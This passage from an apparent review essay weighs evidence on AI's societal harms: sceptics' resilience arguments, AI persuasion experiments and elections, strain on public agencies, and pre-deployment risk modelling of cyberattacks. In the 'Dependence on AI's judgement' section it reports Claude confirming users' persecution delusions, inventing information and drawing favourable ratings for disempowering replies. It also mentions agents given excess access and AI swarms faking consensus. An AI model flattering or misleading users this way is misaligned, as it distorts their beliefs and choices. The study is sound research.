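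Even without safety concerns, organisations take time to change. Electricity did little for American productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they gained much from it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays a similar argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that even if AI speeds up its own improvement, the institutions that use it won't speed up to match.

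### Cars and social media

In response to the structural view's worry about competition, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to neglect safety end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Steamboat companies, mines and meatpackers all once competed by neglecting safety. In the driverless car industry, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute part of Cruise's failure to the loss of its licence, while the more cautious Waymo moved ahead.

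They admit that social media turned out differently. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do.

Diffuse harms from AI are more like those of social media, because they are hard to trace to a source. If nobody can tell how much of a court's backlog comes from chatbots, customers and regulators don't know whom to punish. The driverless-car example therefore gives little reason to expect competition and regulation to correct such harms.

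### Why sceptics prefer resilience

Governments can restrict AI models or help society withstand harmful uses of them. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly prefer the second approach, because a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A fraudster may ask it to summarise someone's public profile and then write a persuasive email, but marketing staff make the same requests every day. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud without preventing legitimate marketing.

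Restrictions also become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. To preserve that lead, governments would have to control more and more models and researchers.

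Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on managing AI risks, uses Hurricane Katrina to make a related point. After the storm killed nearly 1,400 people, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure, as well as the broken levee, had contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a safer model may not prevent much harm if the agency or hospital exposed to it is already failing.

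To build resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend more competition and open models, partly so that one model's weaknesses don't affect everyone. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and suggest pursuing them cautiously. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument against regulation doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

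### Adaptation at each link

Bernardi and colleagues describe how adaptation could work in practice. Using their causal chain from development to impact, they look for measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against the initial harm or remedy its consequences. One of their three examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

Governments could discourage the attack by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and they could learn to spot intruders earlier. The grid's operator could use AI to find and repair weaknesses, and could exchange warnings with other operators. If the power still fails, hospitals with backup generators can keep working, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner. Compensation would spread the remaining cost.

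Suppose, using invented figures, that terrorists make 40 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes €50 million of damage. The expected loss is €200 million a year. If better policing cuts the number of attempts, better defences cut the success rate, and better preparation cuts the damage per success, each by 30%, the expected loss falls to about €69 million. These three modest improvements would therefore almost make up for AI tripling the number of attempts.

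Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures only as illustrations and don't assess whether they would work. They define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and check the results. They note that smoking rates took decades to fall, and warn that AI may change faster than institutions can. Adaptation is least useful when harm becomes irreversible before society has completed these steps.

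### The cost of waiting

Sceptics argue that an account of AI's externalities should include the benefits to third parties. For example, Google has added language models to its tools for finding faults in open-source software. Anyone who uses that software is safer when Google finds a fault, even if they pay Google nothing. A restriction that kept such models from defenders would remove this benefit.

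Delay can be costly too. A 2023 study by McKinsey and the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited in City Journal, estimated that wide adoption of AI could cut annual American health spending by 5 to 10%. If a country spends 100 billion euros a year on health care and could eventually save 5%, it would lose 25 billion euros in savings if steadily rising adoption took 30 years instead of 20 to reach everyone. Ignoring discounting, a rule that causes this delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 25 billion euros' worth of harm.

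Some economic models of harm include such benefits. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner weighs the yearly gain from a new technology against the expected damage, and Gans's model includes what society learns by using the technology. The sceptics' point applies mainly to accounts that list only harms.

It also applies only to tools that work. Faster adoption of the sepsis tool would have brought more false alarms rather than more savings. And if institutions take decades to change, removing a restriction may speed up adoption very little. Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulation can help a technology spread. When the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones rose rapidly.

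### How slow is adoption?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Economy-wide data mostly support the sceptics so far. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the journalist Derek Thompson that American growth has been average and unemployment below 5%, and that employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But national averages can hide losses in particular groups, and their first essay reported substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

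Figures on how many people use AI can make it look more important than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. In a survey discussed in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, most American doctors said they used AI, but much of this use was for routine work such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care* describes hospitals as more comfortable using AI for administration than for treating patients.

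These figures predate the latest models, and use can jump when a product changes. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a switch that selected them automatically, and their use rose sharply. The apparently slow adoption was partly due to product design.

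Most of the organisations in the survey that Choi cites gave their AI agents more access than necessary. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will have to perform well in minor tasks before anyone gives it power over important ones.

AI can also cause harm long before it has spread deeply into organisations, which is a more serious problem for the sceptics. In most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people used AI only to write text, but even this was enough to strain public services. Claimants learned to use chatbots faster than agencies learned to deal with the results. In such cases, slow adoption by institutions makes the harm worse.

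Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this point. They write that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. The same reasoning applies to a claimant who means no harm.

The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for the newsletter's earlier argument that risks become real when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, because the attack happened during a test. But OpenAI's estimate that monitoring would have given early warning supports the sceptics' confidence in ordinary controls.

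### How quickly defences follow

Software security is a good test of adaptation, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. Programs that find software faults far faster than any human expert have long been free to download. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these programs eventually helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders know their own systems better. But they admit that early computer worms gave attackers the advantage for a time, when even 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

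Early reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos suggest that repairing software faults is the bottleneck. The blogger jessleao reports in *Holy Mythos* that developers had fully repaired less than 1% of the potential faults the model had found. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the security company VulnCheck could directly link only one entry in the public catalogue of software faults to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to use the model for defence. These figures don't establish that the defence has failed, because both date from spring 2026, soon after the model's restricted release, and some of the potential faults may turn out to be harmless.

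The speed of repair affects how long systems stay exposed to attack. Suppose defenders get a new model four months before attackers do. A software company that needs two months to repair its systems finishes before attackers get the model, but a hospital that needs ten months is exposed for six. Keeping the model from attackers for another two months would cut the hospital's exposure to four months. Helping the hospital finish its repairs in five months would cut it to one, even without the extra delay.

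Restriction and resilience can thus work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could give defenders time. They worry most about schools, hospitals and small government agencies, because these often lack the staff to use that time.

### When the damaged institution must do the repairs

The most serious objection to relying on adaptation comes from the erosion view, which holds that damage can reduce the capacity to repair it. An overwhelmed agency, for example, has less time to redesign its forms.

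Kapoor and Narayanan's own explanation of why governments have neglected resilience strengthens this objection. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of added procedures and opportunities for veto had left the US government bad at all of these even before AI caused any extra strain. They still prefer to fix ordinary policymaking, because governments will need it for other technologies too.

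Sceptics have a good case for relying on adaptation when many organisations can respond independently. If an agency fails to warn people about phishing, for example, email companies can still filter the messages. The case is weaker when a single public body must respond, since only a court can clear its own backlog of cases and only an election office can certify a count.

### What would change sceptics' minds

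Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that a new model's test scores would not count against their view, because they believe the model's effects will be gradual however capable it is. They call the core of their view, that AI affects society through a long chain of human decisions, almost a tautology. The testable part is how long that chain takes.

Rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would count against the sceptical view. Sceptics call the adoption rate of new applications a key measure to track, but don't say what rate would contradict their view. One reasonable test would be whether hospitals, banks and courts let AI make a large share of important decisions without human review within a few years. Researchers would have to count those decisions, because the number of people with access to a chatbot is a poor measure of them.

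Evidence that attackers were gaining a lasting advantage would undermine the case for resilience. A rise in successful attacks on neglected systems would mostly confirm what Kapoor and Narayanan already fear. But if attacks also kept succeeding against organisations that used the best defensive AI and fixed faults quickly, investing in defence would look much less promising.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the ability to repeatedly improve its own design. In 2025 they thought this was far off and that a self-improving system would still face obstacles outside the laboratory. To test this, researchers would have to check whether faster progress in AI research also shortened the time companies and governments took to use the results.

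Finally, their original essay predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An experiment in which people give a small sum to charity wouldn't settle the second prediction, because people often do that anyway. But if AI could regularly talk people into decisions that seriously harm them, and trained humans could not, sceptics would have less reason to trust that people will remain in control.

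## Does AI use measurably destabilise politics?

AI can change people's opinions in experiments, and it has probably lengthened the queues at some public offices. There is much less evidence that changed opinions lead to disputed elections, or that longer queues lead to a state that can't do its work. Each of these links needs its own evidence, because even a good experiment on persuasion can't show that voters will reject an election result.

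### Persuasion in experiments

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with either another participant or GPT-4 for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and other details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with it were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no such details. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the details was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a human.

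The 81% comes from the comparison with humans, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 persuades better with personal data than without, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of this. The original article did report a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data (P = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, so the advantage may be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weaker support than it seemed for the common fear that AI will manipulate voters by tailoring its arguments to each of them.

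Other experiments also found little evidence that tailoring political messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's messages changed minds, but that tailoring them made no significant difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

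The best evidence on how AI compares with skilled people at persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and six leading AI models. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

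| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most later returned for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by about four points.

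AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

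The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These results are hard to dismiss, but the test conditions favoured AI. Strangers communicated only in writing, the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, and canvassers normally rely on more than typing.

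A chatbot that persuades better than a person typing may still be no more persuasive than a good advert, which is a campaign's more usual alternative. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with over 10,000 Americans. In the first, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher increased support for immigrants' access to state benefits by about the same amount. In the second, the chatbot did no better than real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Both experiments used older models, so a current one might do better.

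AI can also affect which candidate people prefer. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief chats with AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, including before the 2024 American election. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is unclear.

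### Why an electorate is harder to move

Participants in an experiment have already agreed to talk to the persuader, usually for pay, whereas a campaign first has to find people willing to talk.

Chen and colleagues ran an advert through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In their first experiment, support for the policy was still about 5 percentage points higher five weeks after the conversation. If the Meta conversations worked equally well, the advert changed the minds of about four people.

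Suppose a campaign shows such an advert to 5 million of a country's 10 million voters. At the same response rate, about 44,000 people talk to the chatbot, and 5% of them, or 2,200, change their minds. If the other side wins back half, the campaign gains 1,100 supporters, about 0.01% of the electorate. That could decide an election as close as Florida's in 2000, when 537 votes out of nearly 6 million separated the candidates, but very few elections are that close. The estimate is also too high, because not everyone who changes their mind about a policy changes their vote.

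People who do respond may also pay less attention than experimental subjects. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of a video advert's experimental effect would remain in the real world, and the median answer was 14%. The researchers had no similar estimate for chatbots.

This affects their finding that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for adverts. To avoid understating the danger from AI, they assumed that adverts keep only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest figure any expert gave, while chatbots keep all of theirs. If adverts instead keep 14%, the experts' median, the same calculation puts them at about $7 per persuaded voter, and campaigns would have little reason to switch to chatbots.

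Most of the effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading protects voters less if the conversations take place in the week before a vote.

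An opponent can counter a political chatbot by running its own or by attacking the first one's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Merely identifying the persuader as an AI may not make it less persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as an AI.

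The part of this argument about exposure is the most likely to go out of date, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that made its own assistant favour one side wouldn't need to advertise to reach them, and rival campaigns couldn't easily respond because they wouldn't see the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, but don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

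None of this yet amounts to destabilisation. Parties have always tried to change people's minds, and AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. An experiment on destabilisation would have to measure a more direct sign of it, such as whether people accept the result of an election their side has lost.

### Elections since 2024

In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many people expected AI fakes to be a large part of that risk and were pessimistic about the year's elections.

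In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined examples collected by the magazine Wired. Their sceptical view of AI gives them a stake in the answer. They found no intent to deceive in half of the examples, because campaigns had used AI for ordinary tasks such as producing publicity. They judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its apps around the major elections of 2024.

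These counts are good evidence against a flood of influential public fakes. They are weaker evidence about private channels, because a collection of fakes that journalists have noticed will miss most of what circulates in closed messaging groups. The counts also don't measure effects on votes, and no opinion poll could detect a campaign that moved 0.05% of voters.

In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The reports described networks of accounts and paid influencers, methods that don't require generative AI. The annulment did not require proof that the campaign had changed the result. Belief in manipulation can therefore do damage that counting fakes, or even measuring changed votes, would miss.

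Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These uses are harder to count than earlier ones because fact-checkers can't see the conversations. A retrospective study would need records from the campaigns or messaging companies.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) anticipate malicious swarms, which they define as groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, divide up the work, and adapt to how people respond. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeat slogans, but a swarm could imitate a whole community and make an unpopular opinion look widely shared. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to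 come first, with people supplying local knowledge and access, and AI supplying translation and volume.

They apply this to Mali and Ethiopia, where armed conflict, restricted media and disputed authority already make politics fragile. In Mali, domestic and foreign groups compete in a fragmented media landscape with few trusted gatekeepers, so a swarm might add more voices that nobody can verify. Ethiopia's government is better able to organise online campaigns itself, so automation could strengthen official narratives instead.

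Reach is limited here too. Only an estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. But the people online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose posts feed radio programmes and conversations. A false consensus could spread this way from social media to people who have never been online. Any clues that a machine made it could be lost along the way, and corrections posted online may not reach the same people.

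This carefully describes how harm could occur in the two countries but does not measure it. The closest thing to a measurement that Schroeder and colleagues cite is a study of one state-backed campaign, which published more articles after adopting AI without any detectable loss of credibility. Several other things would have to happen before the extra articles weakened a government.

### Strain on public agencies

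Evidence that AI use can strain institutions is stronger for public agencies than for elections. Courts and records offices count the filings and requests they receive, so a surge is easier to measure than a change in voters' opinions.

An early experiment showed that one person with a weak language model could dominate a public consultation. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used such a model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. When Weiss tested people on similar texts, they could not reliably distinguish them from human writing. He then told the agency, which removed his comments. The experiment does not show how often people submit comments this way.

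The collection by Schmitz and colleagues is still the best source of real cases. The rise in German social courts' caseload is the kind of evidence needed for the institutional view, because it is a change in a quantity that matters to a particular institution. But officials' explanations for the rise can't replace a comparison with similar courts where fewer people used AI.

Activists needed no advanced tools to flood Arizona's election offices with records requests, so what matters is how much larger or more frequent AI makes such floods. Measuring this well would still be only the first step in showing that AI destabilises politics. Destabilisation would also require the offices to lose capacity for years, or the people they serve poorly to stop accepting their decisions.

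If an agency responds to a backlog by using AI to decide which submissions deserve a person's attention, the sorting may favour some groups over others. This harm would be harder to see than the backlog, because the queue would get shorter and the usual statistics would show an improvement. To detect it, researchers would have to submit comparable appeals in different styles and check which ones reach an official.

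### Dependence on AI's judgement

Some of AI's influence comes from users' own requests rather than from a campaign. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four named researchers work for Anthropic.

A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write a comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents their position, they have taken part in politics without expressing their own view. Losing a skill or asking for advice doesn't by itself count as disempowerment.

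A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common of the three severe types was severe "reality distortion potential", in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. The team also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

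| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her values | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | None found |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

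In one group of conversations, Claude treated ordinary events as proof that intelligence agencies or criminal networks were persecuting the user. Some users acted on such beliefs, for instance by ending relationships or preparing public announcements, and most of them expressed no regret. In a separate set of rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Training models mainly on such ratings could make the problem worse, though a standard Anthropic model for scoring answers neither favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering replies in a test.

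The rates are less precise than they appear. Claude itself classified the conversations, and although its ratings were within one severity level of a human's over 95% of the time, even a small error rate matters when events are rare. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors make the rates too low, because an initial filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who come to regret following advice may never return to say so.

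The team also found that potential disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. They don't know why. Claude, its users, or the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues connect their work to gradual disempowerment, the fear that people will slowly lose influence over society. Their study makes one early step more plausible because it finds that some people hand over important judgements to AI. It doesn't measure trust in elections, political views or voting. Delusions are a serious problem for the people who have them and their families, but they become a political problem only if enough of those people believe the same thing or act together.

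### Lost jobs and radical votes

The link between automation and voting rests on much better political data, but almost all of it concerns robots and older software. *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It measures exposure using estimates of the jobs each person would probably have held before the robots came, because robots might already have pushed some people into other work. People who were more exposed by this measure supported the radical right more, even when attitudes such as nativism were accounted for.

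In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in American labour markets with more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. The regional pattern is informative, but the claim about the three states deserves caution because Trump won each by less than one percentage point, so almost any factor that helped him could have been decisive.

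Other technology has had the opposite effect. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied the spread of computers and software through British industries. Moderately and highly educated workers mostly gained from it, and those who gained became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives, and to support whichever party was in government. The political effect of automation seems to depend on who loses from it and how many others gain.

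The robot studies are difficult to extend to generative AI, which can write, program and answer customers but can't weld a car door. The workers most exposed to it often work in offices, live in large cities and have more education than factory workers. They might turn to a different party than factory workers did, or to none. Jacobs's survey gives some idea of workers' attitudes, and Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliamentary speeches gives some idea of politicians' responses, but neither tracks how people vote after losing a job to AI.

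Even a proven link between AI use and support for radical parties would be only partial evidence of destabilisation. If angry workers elect a new party and it governs within the law, elections have worked as intended. Researchers would also need to study what the party does next, such as whether it accepts defeat and obeys the courts.

### When AI makes a regime more stable

AI can also make a government harder to challenge. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) used records of government contracts and reports of local unrest to study facial recognition in China. It found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

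An area that has just had protests may calm down whether or not it buys surveillance technology. The study therefore used the weather, which affects how many people protest but not earlier decisions to buy cameras. Weather that normally brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software, including for commercial customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

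This is some of the clearest evidence that an AI system has had a political effect outside an experiment, and the effect is the opposite of the disorder usually predicted. But it would be misleading to call this good for stability, because protests can fall either when people have fewer grievances or when they become afraid to express them. By the four signs of destabilisation used earlier, unrest declined while a check on rulers weakened.

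The finding may not apply elsewhere, because facial recognition works differently from a chatbot and China had a powerful security apparatus before it bought the technology. The data would also miss any unrest that the media never reported, and the authorities might have become better at keeping protests out of the news. Still, the study supports part of the erosion view's argument about automated force, because it suggests that technology can reduce citizens' ability to threaten a ruler long before machines replace the police.

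### What would settle the rest

The best-supported claims are that AI can change people's opinions in a conversation and that facial recognition has helped Chinese authorities suppress unrest. AI has very probably increased the workload of some public agencies, though by an unknown amount. The other claims are only plausible: that AI persuasion changes national election results, that dependence on chatbots alters politics, and that job losses from generative AI will lead people to vote for radical parties or candidates.

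More laboratory experiments on persuasion would add little. A better study would take place in a real campaign. The campaign would offer voters a chatbot in some randomly chosen precincts and its usual adverts in the others. Researchers would then compare the votes in the two groups of precincts and survey voters on whether they accepted the result.

Such a study would have to be large to detect a small effect. Suppose the change in a party's vote share typically varies between precincts by about 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a point, researchers would need about 500 precincts. For an effect of 0.05 points, they would need about 50,000. A study of ordinary size could therefore rule out a large effect, but not a small one that could still decide a very close race.

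Researchers could compare similar public agencies in the same country, some of which accept appeals online and others only in person. If appeals to both groups rose together until chatbots became popular, and then only the online agencies were flooded, AI would be the likely cause. Researchers could then follow the same agencies for several years to see whether they recovered.

Studying dependence on AI requires following people over time instead of analysing single conversations. A company could randomly give consenting users a more or less agreeable version of its assistant for six months, and independent researchers could measure their political beliefs before, during and after. For the political effects of job changes, the best source would be existing surveys that track the same workers' employment and votes every year. Researchers could link these surveys to records of when each employer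 introduced generative AI, and check whether workers' political views changed before or after their jobs did.

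## Can the harms be modelled before deployment?

Field experiments and comparisons between agencies can measure harm only once people are using an AI system. But a company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs an estimate beforehand. Analysts produce one by building a risk model. They set out the steps from a hazard, such as an AI system that can write malicious software, to a harm, such as a hospital losing its patients' records. Then they estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow.

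Modelling harms before deployment is an approach from nuclear and aerospace engineering. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller failures whose probabilities engineers could estimate. Regulators can use such estimates to set limits on risk itself. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies' safety policies instead set thresholds for what a model can do. Those thresholds leave open how much harm to expect.

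### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from a harm and works backwards to its causes. Suppose criminals want to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The hospital loses its records if the attackers get in and its backups fail. Attackers can get in through a fraudulent email, which has a 10% chance of working in a given year, or through an unrepaired software fault, which has a 5% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If backups fail 20% of the time, the hospital has a 2.9% chance of losing its records each year (0.145 × 0.2).

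An event tree works forwards from a single event. After a break-in, the backups work 80% of the time and the hospital soon recovers. If they fail, neighbouring hospitals can take its emergency patients 70% of the time. A break-in therefore ends in a quick recovery in 80% of cases, in lost records but no untreated emergencies in 14%, and in untreated emergencies in 6%.

Multiplying 14.5% by 20% is correct only if break-ins and failed backups are unrelated. If they share a cause, a Bayesian network can represent it. The network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, where each event has a table of its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

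Suppose half of all hospitals have too few IT staff. These hospitals have a 24% chance of a break-in each year, and their backups fail 35% of the time. Both figures are 5% at the other half. The averages are still 14.5% and 20%, but now the two failures tend to happen at the same hospitals. The average chance of losing records is therefore 4.3% a year, about 50% higher than the fault tree's 2.9%.

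The network also helps analysts update their estimates when they get new information. If they learn that attackers have got into a hospital, the chance that it is short of staff rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that its backups will fail rises from 20% to 30%.

### The six-step method

Murray and colleagues, of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, combine these tools in a six-step method and illustrate it with cyberattacks. First they choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method of attack gives 560 possibilities, so they look for a small set that is realistic, has precedents and covers the main ways AI could help attackers.

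Next they split each scenario into four factors: how many groups try such an attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and copying its data. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But each split leaves out some routes to success, and experts who imagine different routes may give estimates that don't fit together.

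The third step is to estimate a baseline (the risk without AI) from past attacks and incident reports. Outside experts then check the figures. To test whether these checks work, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

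The fourth step is to choose evidence of what AI can do. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap to run and apply to any model. In the fifth step, experts translate test results into real-world effects. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malicious software if it has full access to an AI that can do every task up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. The result depends heavily on their judgement, because no data directly connect a benchmark score to the success of real attacks.

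The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible losses.

### How uncertainty grows

In an invented example, 100 groups each attempt 5 attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. That makes 20 successful attacks and $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises the figures to 150 groups, 10 attempts each and a 6% success rate, there are 90 successful attacks and $90 million of damage. The total is 4.5 times as high, although no single factor has more than doubled.

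Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. Suppose experts are 90% confident that each of the four factors, including the damage per attack, lies between half and twice its best guess. The table shows what this implies for the yearly total if the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| How the factors are related | 90% range for yearly damage | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $23 million to $360 million | $128 million |
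| Moderately correlated (0.5) | $10 million to $806 million | $219 million |
| Perfectly correlated | $6 million to $1.4 billion | $373 million |

Even with independent factors, the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. If the factors are high or low together, their errors no longer cancel out, and the average rises because a few combinations produce very large harms.

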